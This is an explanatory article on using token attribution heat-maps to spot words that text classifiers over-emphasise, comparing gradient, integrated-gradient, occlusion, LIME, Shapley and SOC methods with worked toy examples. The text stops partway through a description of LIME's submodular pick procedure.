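# Reading Token Attribution Heat-Maps to Find Words a Text Classifier Over-Emphasises

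## What a token heat-map shows and what its reader has to judge

A token attribution heat-map colours each word, or piece of a word, in a text to show how much it contributed to one decision by a text classifier. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts under fixed labels such as "spam" and "not spam". One use of these maps is finding faults. If a filter for abusive comments depends heavily on the word "Muslim", someone who looks at the map can notice this and object. The practice grew out of work around 2010 on simple programs that sorted emails and interview transcripts. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, whose workings nobody can read directly.

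### From words to a label

Developers train a text classifier on thousands of labelled texts. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare surname may enter a neural model as two or three tokens, each with its own colour in the map.

The simplest kind of classifier has one weight for each word in its vocabulary. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use one to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It adds up the weights of the words in the review and puts the total through the logistic function:

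p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the total, called the logit, and p is the probability of the label "positive". The logit can be any number, and when it is above zero, p is above one half. A neural network computes its logit through a much longer calculation, but converts it to a probability in essentially the same way.

The invented review "Even Spielberg and an Oscar cannot save this dull script" is clearly negative. A hypothetical word-weight classifier adds 1.9 for "Spielberg", 1.3 for "Oscar" and 0.2 for "save", subtracts 1.6 for "dull", 0.7 for "cannot" and 0.1 for "script", and gives the remaining words no weight. The resulting logit is 1.0, which corresponds to a 0.73 probability that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it positive.

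In the heat-map, green marks tokens that raised the logit and red marks tokens that lowered it, with a deeper shade for a larger effect. "Spielberg" is deep green and "Oscar" somewhat lighter. "Dull" is strong red, "cannot" is a weaker red, "save" and "script" have a faint tint, and the other four words are white. The colours represent a row of numbers, which Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, define as a sequence of attribution scores, one for each element of the input. A method that produces these scores is called a feature attribution method. For the word-weight classifier, the scores are the weights, and anyone can check them by removing a word. Without "Spielberg", the logit falls to −0.9, the probability falls to 0.29, and the label flips. For a neural network, the scores have to come from a separate calculation, and different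 calculations can give different colours.

### Why a good test score does not rule this out

Developers normally test a classifier on texts they held back from training, but these usually come from the same collection as the training texts. Many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, so his name goes with the positive label in both sets, and counting the name as praise lowers a classifier's test score little or not at all. Wang and Culotta point out that the errors appear later, when Spielberg makes a bad film and the classifier labels its reviews positive.

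A feature of this kind is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Many papers call it a shortcut. Such cues can have large weights. Wang and Culotta plotted eight heavily weighted words from a classifier trained on film reviews and judged half of them spurious, including "spielberg" and "animated". The surname of the action actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight than the word "failure". The problem also occurs in models that don't assign a weight to each word. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined where a trained model places words relative to one another and found "Spielberg" among words that genuinely indicate a positive review.

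A recent audit of a fake-news collection illustrates how far a test score can mislead. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) studied a widely used set of some 45,000 articles in which all the genuine ones came from the news agency Reuters. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, then trained a small neural network on what was left. The network reached an F1 score of 0.9993 on held-back articles (F1 combines two measures of accuracy and has a maximum of 1). But none of the three models in the audit did better than always guessing the more common label when tested on a separately built collection of political claims.

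The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, though the code is public. When Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted single words, a simple classifier still scored 0.926, because the models had learned the publishers' house style, which is spread across the whole text. A heat-map is good at exposing a single over-emphasised word, but it is much less useful for fixing a model that relies slightly on every word.

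### The reader's task

A person who looks for over-emphasised tokens in the Spielberg review has to do roughly the following.

1. Read the sentence as ordinary text.
2. Decide what the label should be. Here it is negative.
3. Look at the strongly coloured tokens, which are "Spielberg", "dull" and "Oscar".
4. Judge for each one whether it ought to count towards the label, and about how much.
5. Write down the suspicion, for instance that the classifier treats a director's name as praise.

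The fourth step is the hardest, but Wang and Culotta offer a workable rule for it. They count a word as genuine evidence if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. A reader can apply the rule by swapping words. Replacing Spielberg's name with an unknown director's leaves a negative review just as negative, whereas replacing "dull" with "brilliant" removes the sentence's complaint. When two annotators sorted heavily weighted words into spurious and genuine ones along these lines, their raw agreement was as high as 96%, and they disagreed mostly over slang and abbreviations. That is encouraging, but their task was easier than a heat-map reader's because they only had to make a yes-or-no decision about each word.

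A token is over-emphasised when its attribution score is larger than a human judge thinks the task warrants. This can include relevant words as well as spurious cues. A prize is some evidence of a film's quality, so a reader might accept a little green on "Oscar" but object to a score nearly as large as that of "dull". There is no correct score to compare it with. Being able to label the review does not settle whether the score is too large either. Hartmann and Sonntag repeat a warning that people who assign the right label may still explain it badly, because explaining takes deeper knowledge.

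The fifth step matters because one map covers only one text. A deep green "Spielberg" in a single review is a reason to check other reviews that contain the name, but it does not establish that the classifier generally relies on it.

### Two judgements in one glance

The suspicion about "Spielberg" contains two claims, that the classifier used the name to reach its label and that it should not have. A reader makes both at once on seeing the word in green, but they rest on quite different evidence.

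To tell whether the model used the word, a reader has to know whether the heat-map is faithful, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model actually used. Knowing about films does not help with this. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heat-map as a set of claims about which parts of the input affected the model's decision. They hold that someone has to test these claims, for example by erasing the most strongly coloured words and checking whether the decision changes. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the map, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the map.

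No measurement on the model can show whether the task justifies using Spielberg's name, because the model learned its weights from data in which the name really did go with praise. Someone who knows what a film review is and what the label is for has to judge that.

Both claims have to be true for the reader to have found a fault, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reader flags the token | Reader passes over it |
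|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the token, and the task does not warrant it | A real cue spotted | A real cue missed |
| The model does not rely on it, or the task does warrant it | A false alarm | An innocent token rightly passed over |

With the invented weights, a reader is right to flag "Spielberg" as a spurious cue and to leave "dull" unflagged. If the developers want the label to depend only on the reviewer's own words of praise or blame, "Oscar" is also a spurious cue, and a reader who accepts it because good films win Oscars has missed it.

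False alarms come about in two ways. The reader may be wrong about the task: someone might flag "cannot" as a mere function word, although the whole sentence turns on it. Or the map may be wrong about the model. If a poor attribution method painted "Even" bright green, a reader would be right that the word deserves no such weight and would still be accusing the classifier of something it never did. A missed cue can likewise be the map's fault, if the method left the guilty word white. (Readers also misjudge the colours themselves, which is a separate source of error.)

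### Why a sensible-looking map proves little

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people judge plausibility by how closely the explanation fits what they already believe about the right way to reach the answer, regardless of whether the model is correct.

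A heat-map can look plausible without showing what the classifier relied on, and this can mislead a reader who is looking for faults. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "A dull script sinks Seagal's latest" as negative, and the map shows "dull" in strong red and "Seagal" in white. The reader sees nothing wrong and moves on. But if the classifier relied on the actor's name and the attribution method failed to pick this up, the reader has missed the very fault they were looking for and may trust the classifier more than they should. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, and give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of reoffending.

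The opposite mistake is to dismiss a map because it looks strange. A strong colour on "Reuters" in the first line of an article could accurately show that a fake-news classifier has learned to recognise the agency, even though the agency's name is no evidence that a particular story is true. Odd-looking maps are often the valuable ones for finding over-emphasised words, and a developer who picks an attribution method because its maps look reasonable may miss them.

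If people do better work with the maps than without them, that is not evidence that the maps are faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the map coloured content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the colours would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

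They argue that every explanation simplifies, so one can always find some input on which it goes wrong. They therefore do not conclude that heat-maps are worthless, and suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task. Researchers have not settled how to measure that. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

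### From explanatory debugging to the 2021 survey

The early studies hardly had this problem, because their classifiers were simple enough to explain directly. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a user could repair a learned classifier much as a programmer repairs code. The program would show its reasons for a label, and the user would point out what was wrong with them. The prototype sorted segments of interview transcripts with a variant of naive Bayes, which uses how often each word occurs under each label. It listed the most influential words and let users add or delete reasons.

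The team tried four versions of the prototype on 74 people with no experience of machine learning, and compared each corrected classifier with one trained only on the users' label changes. All four versions displayed the program's reasons, but only the one that also showed the program's confidence in each label and the balance between labels brought a significant gain, 18% on average. With the others, many of the corrections did more harm than good. Participants also struggled with reasons based on something being absent, such as "there is no question mark here". A heat-map cannot show such reasons, because it colours only words that are present.

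Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues came closer to the modern heat-map in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). Their program sorted messages about hockey and baseball and showed the words behind each decision in blue or green, depending on which sport they indicated, with stronger evidence in a larger font. Of 77 participants, the 40 who saw these explanations and could adjust the words scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked than those who could only label messages. After half an hour, their classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the label-only group. That advantage depended on the classifier using a short list of words. When the team retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87, partly because they had labelled about four times as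 many messages.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed 15 studies in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* and fitted them to a three-step workflow. People receive explanations of the model, they give feedback on those explanations, and the developers use the feedback to update the model, either once or in several rounds. Judging the coloured tokens in the Spielberg review belongs to the second step. In the third, the developers might delete the name from the training texts and retrain the classifier.

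In nine of the 15 studies in the survey, the explanations were post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computed them after training without changing the model. The reader's judgement of a word can then be no more reliable than the method that coloured it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also repeat other researchers' complaint that simple clean-up of the text, such as removing punctuation and blanking out names, would have fixed many of the faults in these experiments without anyone looking at an explanation.

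## How gradient-based and perturbation-based methods score each token

Attribution methods can disagree sharply about the same word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to one film-review sentence, using the same trained neural network each time. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth scored it in between. A developer checking whether the network relied on people's names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

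Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically). They trace much of the disagreement to choices built into each method, such as how it defines a word's absence. A reader therefore needs to know roughly what the scores measure before deciding from a heat-map that a classifier over-emphasises a word.

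Most methods belong to one of two families. Gradient-based methods measure how steeply the model's output changes as the numbers that represent a token change. Perturbation-based methods remove or replace tokens and run the model again. (Layer-wise relevance propagation does neither, and instead passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time.)

### A model with only two words

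An invented model small enough to work out by hand shows where the methods differ. Let a be 1 if a review contains "Spielberg" and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for "Oscar". The logit for the label "positive" is

z = 2a + b + 3ab

A review with neither word has a logit of 0. "Spielberg" alone gives 2, "Oscar" alone gives 1, and the two together give 6. The extra 3 comes from the last term, an interaction, which counts only when both words are present. A word-weight classifier cannot contain interactions, but neural networks contain many. Since the 3 belongs to neither word alone, an attribution method can split it between the words, count it twice or leave it out.

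### Gradients, and how a list of slopes becomes one colour

A neural network does not receive a word as a 0 or a 1. It looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that it learned during training. Write x_i for the embedding of token i and f(x) for the logit of the whole text. The gradient for that token is

g_i = ∂f(x) / ∂x_i

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would rise if that number increased slightly and everything else stayed the same.

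A heat-map shows one number per token, so each token's list must be reduced to a single number. Bastings and colleagues report that researchers have used the following reductions, written here for an embedding of d numbers.

- Mean: (g_i1 + … + g_id) / d
- L1 norm: |g_i1| + … + |g_id|
- L2 norm: √(g_i1² + … + g_id²)
- Dot product with the embedding: g_i1·x_i1 + … + g_id·x_id

Gradient times input scores a token by the dot product of its gradient and its embedding. For a token with embedding (2, 1) and gradient (3, −4), the dot product is 2, while the gradient's mean is −0.5, its L1 norm is 7 and its L2 norm is 5. The token is therefore evidence for the label under the dot product, weak evidence against it under the mean, and a strong influence in an unstated direction under either norm.

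The mean is hard to defend because slopes of opposite sign cancel. A gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of zero even though the logit is sensitive to the token. The norms avoid this. The L2 norm is the steepest slope that any small movement of the embedding could produce, so it measures how sensitive the logit is to the token. The dot product instead estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed the same.

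A norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token pushed the prediction towards positive or negative. In the earlier Spielberg review, "Spielberg" had a weight of 1.9 and "dull" a weight of −1.6. A map without signs would show both in nearly the same shade of one colour. The classifier wrongly called that review positive, and a reader using this map could not tell the words that pushed it towards the mistake from the words that pushed against it. Some researchers have rejected the L2 norm for this reason, although it did very well at finding planted cues in one of the two kinds of network that Bastings and colleagues tested.

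In the two-word model each word is a single number, so its gradient is already a single number too. If a and b can take values between 0 and 1, the slope for "Spielberg" is 2 + 3b and the slope for "Oscar" is 1 + 3a. With both words present, the slopes are 5 and 4. Gradient times input gives the same scores, because a and b are both 1. The scores add up to 9 although the logit is 6, because each score includes the whole interaction.

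Gradients can also understate an input's contribution where the output has stopped rising, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input's gradient score is zero, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

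### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients (IG) to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input x′, which stands for an empty text, and moves in a straight line to the real text, collecting slopes along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. The score is the average slope between these two points multiplied by the distance between them. To score a token, the user calculates this for each number in its embedding and adds up the results.

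In the two-word model, the path starts with both words absent, and a and b both equal α at every point. The slope for "Spielberg" is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5, and the slope for "Oscar" is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5. IG has divided the interaction equally between the two words, and their scores add up to 6, the actual logit. IG scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the text and for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

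A computer averages the slopes at a limited number of steps along the line because it cannot evaluate every point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output changed less smoothly.

They also used the method to find a bad cue in their network, which sorted questions by the type of answer needed, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Much of the colour fell on sensible phrases like "how many", but the map for a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley showed that the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

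The 2017 paper supported IG with a set of axioms, properties that any good method ought to have, and argued that only methods of this type satisfy them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and provides four new sets of conditions for IG and related methods. A sound proof of this kind shows that only one method has certain mathematical properties, but it doesn't establish whether someone looking for a misused word needs those properties.

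### Occlusion

Occlusion is much easier to grasp. Replace one token with a filler, run the model again and record how far the output drops:

score_i = f(x) − f(x with token i replaced)

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) fills the removed token's place with padding tokens, which are normally used to bring short texts up to a common length. The score measures the effect of removing that one token while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Without "Spielberg", the two-word model's logit falls from 6 to 1, a drop of 5. Without "Oscar", it falls to 2, a drop of 4. The drops again total 9, because removing either word removes the whole interaction.

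An occlusion score can be correct and still mislead. Jin and colleagues give the example of a sentence containing "not interesting". Deleting "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so the word correctly gets a negative score there. But a reader who sees "interesting" in red may wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned to treat the word itself as negative.

### LIME and Shapley values

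LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many words at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure.

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple word-weight model to these outputs, and use its weights as the scores.

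The fit chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(c) × (f(c) − w·c′)²

where c is a copy of the text, c′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept, and π(c) is its closeness to the original. Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the user picks the width σ. LIME thus gives the word weights that best imitate the classifier on texts similar to this one. The method also sets a limit, K, on how many words may have a non-zero weight. A word that misses the cut stays white even if it had some effect.

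Small changes to LIME's setup can produce different maps of the same model. The two-word example has four possible copies, with logits 0, 2, 1 and 6. If all four count equally and the fit includes a constant, the weights are 3.5 for "Spielberg" and 2.5 for "Oscar", the same as IG. Without a constant, as in the formula above, they are 3 and 2. If the fit includes a constant but gives the empty copy almost no weight, the word weights are 5 and 4, the same as occlusion.

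Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the words, and v(S) is the logit when only the words in the set S are present. With n words in the set N, the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and noting how much each raises the logit when it arrives. The Shapley value is a word's average contribution over all possible orders. If "Spielberg" comes first it adds 2, and "Oscar" then adds 4. If "Oscar" comes first it adds 1, and "Spielberg" then adds 5. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5.

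The cost grows quickly. Ten words can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and twenty words in more than a million, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values if the copies have the right weights. A copy that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

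(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight becomes infinite for the full text and for the empty one, which forces the fitted model to match both exactly. They called this version Kernel SHAP, and people often use "SHAP" for the whole approach.

IG and Shapley values agree on the two-word model but can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. IG gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because only that input ever limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective, but a heat-map user has to choose between them, usually without noticing.

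### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues designed sampling and occlusion (SOC) to score a word separately from its surroundings. SOC replaces the words near the target with alternatives drawn from a language model, a program that predicts likely words, and performs occlusion in each new version of the sentence:

φ(p) = (1/M) Σ [ f(x with new neighbours) − f(x with new neighbours and p replaced by padding) ]

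Here p is the target word or phrase and M is the number of sampled versions. The main experiments used 20 samples and replaced 10 words next to the target. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method would try various words on either side of it, remove "very" each time and average the effect.

In the two-word model, if every sample replaces "Oscar" with something neutral, "Spielberg" scores 2. "Oscar" scores 1 when "Spielberg" is replaced in the same way, so the two scores leave out the interaction completely. If a share q of the samples contains a word that works like "Oscar", the score for "Spielberg" rises to 2 + 3q. SOC therefore measures a word's usual effect in sentences of this kind. That is arguably more useful for finding words a classifier routinely over-emphasises, but it may not explain why this particular review got its label. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues applied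 this approach to hate speech in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020).

The original paper gives two kinds of evidence for SOC. On a collection of film reviews, SOC's word scores for the BERT network had a correlation of 0.63 with the weights of a simple word-weight classifier, against 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. Its phrase scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of how positive each phrase was, against 0.41. These differences are large, but the first comparison measures similarity to a different model's weights, and the second measures agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

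### When either word would be enough

A second invented model exposes a more serious problem. Let the logit be

z = min(1, a + b)

so that "Spielberg" or "Oscar" is enough to raise it to 1, and having both adds nothing. The classifier depends entirely on these two words. Yet if a review contains both, removing "Spielberg" leaves the logit at 1, and so does removing "Oscar". Occlusion gives both words zero. The gradient is also zero, since a + b is 2 and the function is flat there. On either map, the only two cues in the model are white.

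IG does better because its path begins at the empty text. The logit rises with both words along the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each word gets 0.5. Shapley values give the same result because they average over both orders, and in each order the word added first raises the logit by 1 while the other adds nothing.

| Method | What the score measures | Scores when z = 2a + b + 3ab | Scores when z = min(1, a + b) |
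|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | Slope of the logit at the text as it stands | 5 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | Average slope between baseline and text, times the distance | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Drop when one token goes missing | 5 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME with equal weights and a constant | Word weights that best imitate the model on shortened copies | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
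| Shapley values | Average gain from adding the word, over all orders | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SOC with neutral neighbours | Average drop when the token goes missing in varied surroundings | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

A token that the heat-map leaves blank may still be a cue. This can happen in many ways in real texts, most simply through repetition. If a news article names "Reuters" twice and one mention is enough to make a classifier call it genuine, deleting either mention alone doesn't change the output, so both are left blank. LIME's text version avoids this problem because its features record only whether a word appears anywhere in the text, so it removes both mentions together.

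A reader who suspects several words can delete them all at once and see whether the label changes. Finding such a group without knowing which words to suspect is harder, because a 200-word text contains 19,900 pairs of words, and removing the cue may require deleting three or more words.

### From word pieces to words

When a model splits a rare name into several pieces, judging the name as a word requires combining their scores. Suppose a model splits "Spielberg" into three pieces with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and keeps "Oscar" whole with a score of 1.3. Adding the pieces gives "Spielberg" 1.9, which is higher than "Oscar", but averaging them gives about 0.63, less than half the score of "Oscar".

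Adding the scores of a word's pieces suits IG, which already adds up scores within each embedding, and it keeps the total correct. It suits norms less well because a norm cannot be negative. A sum of norms therefore tends to grow with the number of pieces, and rare names will look important partly because they are split into more of them. With occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, the user can avoid adding scores by removing all the pieces of a word together, which can give a different result. If any one piece is enough for the model to recognise a name, occlusion gives zero to each piece and a large score to the whole word.

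When a map colours the pieces of a word separately, a strong colour on "berg" may puzzle a reader who would have objected at once to a strong colour on "Spielberg".

### The settings a user has to choose

The baseline input matters most for IG. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They admit that it matches no real input, but argue that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero can reasonably represent no information. Others use the average embedding, or the embedding of a padding, mask or unknown-word token. Bastings and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed IG's results for BERT considerably, while going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed them little.

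The scores depend on the baseline, which is the text the review is compared with. In the first two-word model, IG from an empty review gives "Spielberg" 3.5 and "Oscar" 2.5. If the baseline is a review that already contains "Oscar" but lacks "Spielberg", the scores become 5 and 0. "Oscar" gets 0 because it is in both texts, which is another way a cue can end up white.

Shapley values raise the same issue, because computing v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are kept, requires choosing what replaces the missing features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish inserting fixed or randomly drawn replacements from averaging the model's output over realistic inputs that contain the features in S. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

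Suppose a classifier's logit is 2 when "Spielberg" is present and 0 otherwise, and the words "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together in the collection. With a neutral filler, "Spielberg" scores 2 and "Steven" scores 0. With averages over realistic reviews, each word scores about 1 if few reviews mention him, because "Steven" implies that "Spielberg" is also present. The equal scores may describe the data fairly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the classifier uses "Steven".

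The results of perturbation methods depend on how words are removed. Bastings and colleagues got better results from LIME in several settings when they replaced words with the unknown-word token than with BERT's mask token. They suspect this is because the unknown-word token had appeared when the model was trained on the task, but the mask token had not. Deleting words was worse on average than replacing them.

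Gradients, IG and ordinary occlusion give the same scores every time, but LIME, sampled Shapley values and SOC use random draws, so the steadiness of their colours depends on the number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives less weight to copies that differ more from the original text, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Bastings and colleagues found that 1,000 copies worked better than 100, especially on long texts, and that 3,000 brought little further gain. An easy precaution is to draw the map twice with different random copies and ignore any colour that does not appear in both.

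Users must also decide whether to explain the logit or the probability. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so large changes in a high logit can barely change the probability. In the first two-word model, the full review has a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Removing "Spielberg" lowers the probability by 0.27, and removing "Oscar" lowers it by 0.12. The score for "Spielberg" is therefore more than double the score for "Oscar" on the probability scale, but only a quarter larger on the logit scale (5 against 4).

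For plain gradients, switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every slope in a text by the same number, p(1 − p), so the relative colours stay the same. Integrated gradients (IG) averages slopes from many points, and that multiplier differs from point to point, so the relative colours can change. This fits Bastings and colleagues' observation that, among the gradient-based methods, the switch made a noticeable difference only to IG.

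Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes a heat-map also states how they made it. For a reader looking for over-emphasised words, the most useful items are the baseline, the treatment of missing words and the output being explained. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the classifier over-emphasises a word that the heat-map leaves white.

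### What happens when the model reads masked text

All the perturbation methods assume that removing a word removes only its information. But a sentence full of mask tokens may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's response may depend more on the masks than on the missing words. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that such unfamiliar inputs could distort Shapley values. IG can have the same problem, because the intermediate points on its path are embeddings that belong to no real word.

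The word-weight classifier from the Spielberg review can show how a mask token distorts occlusion scores. Suppose the classifier subtracted 1 from the logit whenever the input contained a mask token. Occlusion would then add 1 to every word's score. "Spielberg" would rise from 1.9 to 2.9, "an" from 0 to 1, "cannot" from −0.7 to 0.3, and "dull" from −1.6 to −0.6. Nine of the ten words would be green. The words would keep the same ranking in this simple case, but a reader who trusted the colours would wrongly conclude that "cannot" pushed the classifier towards a positive label.

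Researchers call this kind of distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked. If p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs, the bias is

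Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares are identical. A classifier that splits complete reviews evenly between two labels but marks 80% of masked reviews as negative would have a bias of 0.19.

Some of the shift in class shares may be legitimate. Masking half the words in each comment should make an abuse filter flag fewer comments, because the insult itself will often be gone. A change in the class shares is therefore a warning sign, but does not prove on its own that the masks have confused the model.

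Sridhar, Xue and Wong's remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a small correction to its outputs. It multiplies the raw outputs by a matrix W and adds a constant b for each class. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's uncorrected prediction on the complete input. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking because the bias changes with the share of the input that is missing.

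They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. For the two text datasets, both made up of medical exam questions, they replaced between 0% and 90% of the words with a placeholder and gave the result to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Across the eight datasets, MCal repeatedly reduced the measured bias, and it often did better than retraining the model on masked inputs, which takes much more computation. This advantage depended on using a separate correction for each level of masking, because a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

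Sridhar and colleagues make a good case that masking can distort a model's output and that a correction that takes little compute can remove much of the measured shift. The evidence that this improves heat-maps of text is much weaker. They showed that LIME and SHAP picked out more useful features after the correction, but the published comparison used brain scans. For text, they offer selected examples from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. In one, a question about a drug's side effects, the correction gave more weight to the telling symptom "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and less to the anatomical term "suprapubic". The new map looks more sensible to a doctor, but this shows only that it is plausible, and they say that it needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

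After the correction, the scores reflect both the model and the correction. Anyone debugging a classifier already in use therefore still needs to check the original model when a word looks suspect in the new map. Replacing that word with another real word is a good way to check, because the sentence remains ordinary text.

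## Crowd workers who removed words and features: the 20 Newsgroups study and FIND

Once a reader has found a suspect word, the simplest repair is to delete it from every training text and retrain the classifier. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which words to delete. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, later asked workers from the same platform which parts of a neural network to switch off. In both studies, workers who knew little about how the model worked made it better at classifying texts from a new source. In the second study, their choices also made one classifier more biased.

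### A classifier that relied on email headers

20 Newsgroups is a collection of posts from online discussion groups that researchers have often used to compare classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) to tell its posts about atheism from those about Christianity by the individual words they contained. An SVM finds the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. This one correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back from training.

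LIME's explanation of one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have no connection with atheism or Christianity. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so the test score did not reveal the problem. According to *LIME*, a 2016 blog post that accompanied the paper, "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test posts, and only two of those were about Christianity.

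The blog post also describes a direct check on one explanation of a prediction by a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). The forest gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" a combined weight of 0.26. If those weights were right, deleting both words would lower the probability to about 0.31, which is roughly what happened. So the model did use these words, though even someone who knows little about religion can see that they are irrelevant to whether a post is about atheism.

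To measure the effect of the misleading words, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each belief. The SVM labelled only 57.3% of these correctly, when guessing would get about half. They also trained a second SVM after removing many of the misleading words with search patterns. It scored 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the first SVM on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, so a developer who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the worse classifier.

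### Choosing which posts to show

Reading an explanation of every post is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure called submodular pick, which chooses a small, varied set of whole posts rather than sentences.

1. Run LIME on every post and record the size of each word's score, ignoring its sign.
2. Add up each word's scores over all the posts and take the square root. This is the word's importance.
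3. Pick the post whose explanation contains the greatest total importance.
4. Keep picking the post that adds the most importance from words not yet shown, until there are as many posts as the reader is willing to look at.

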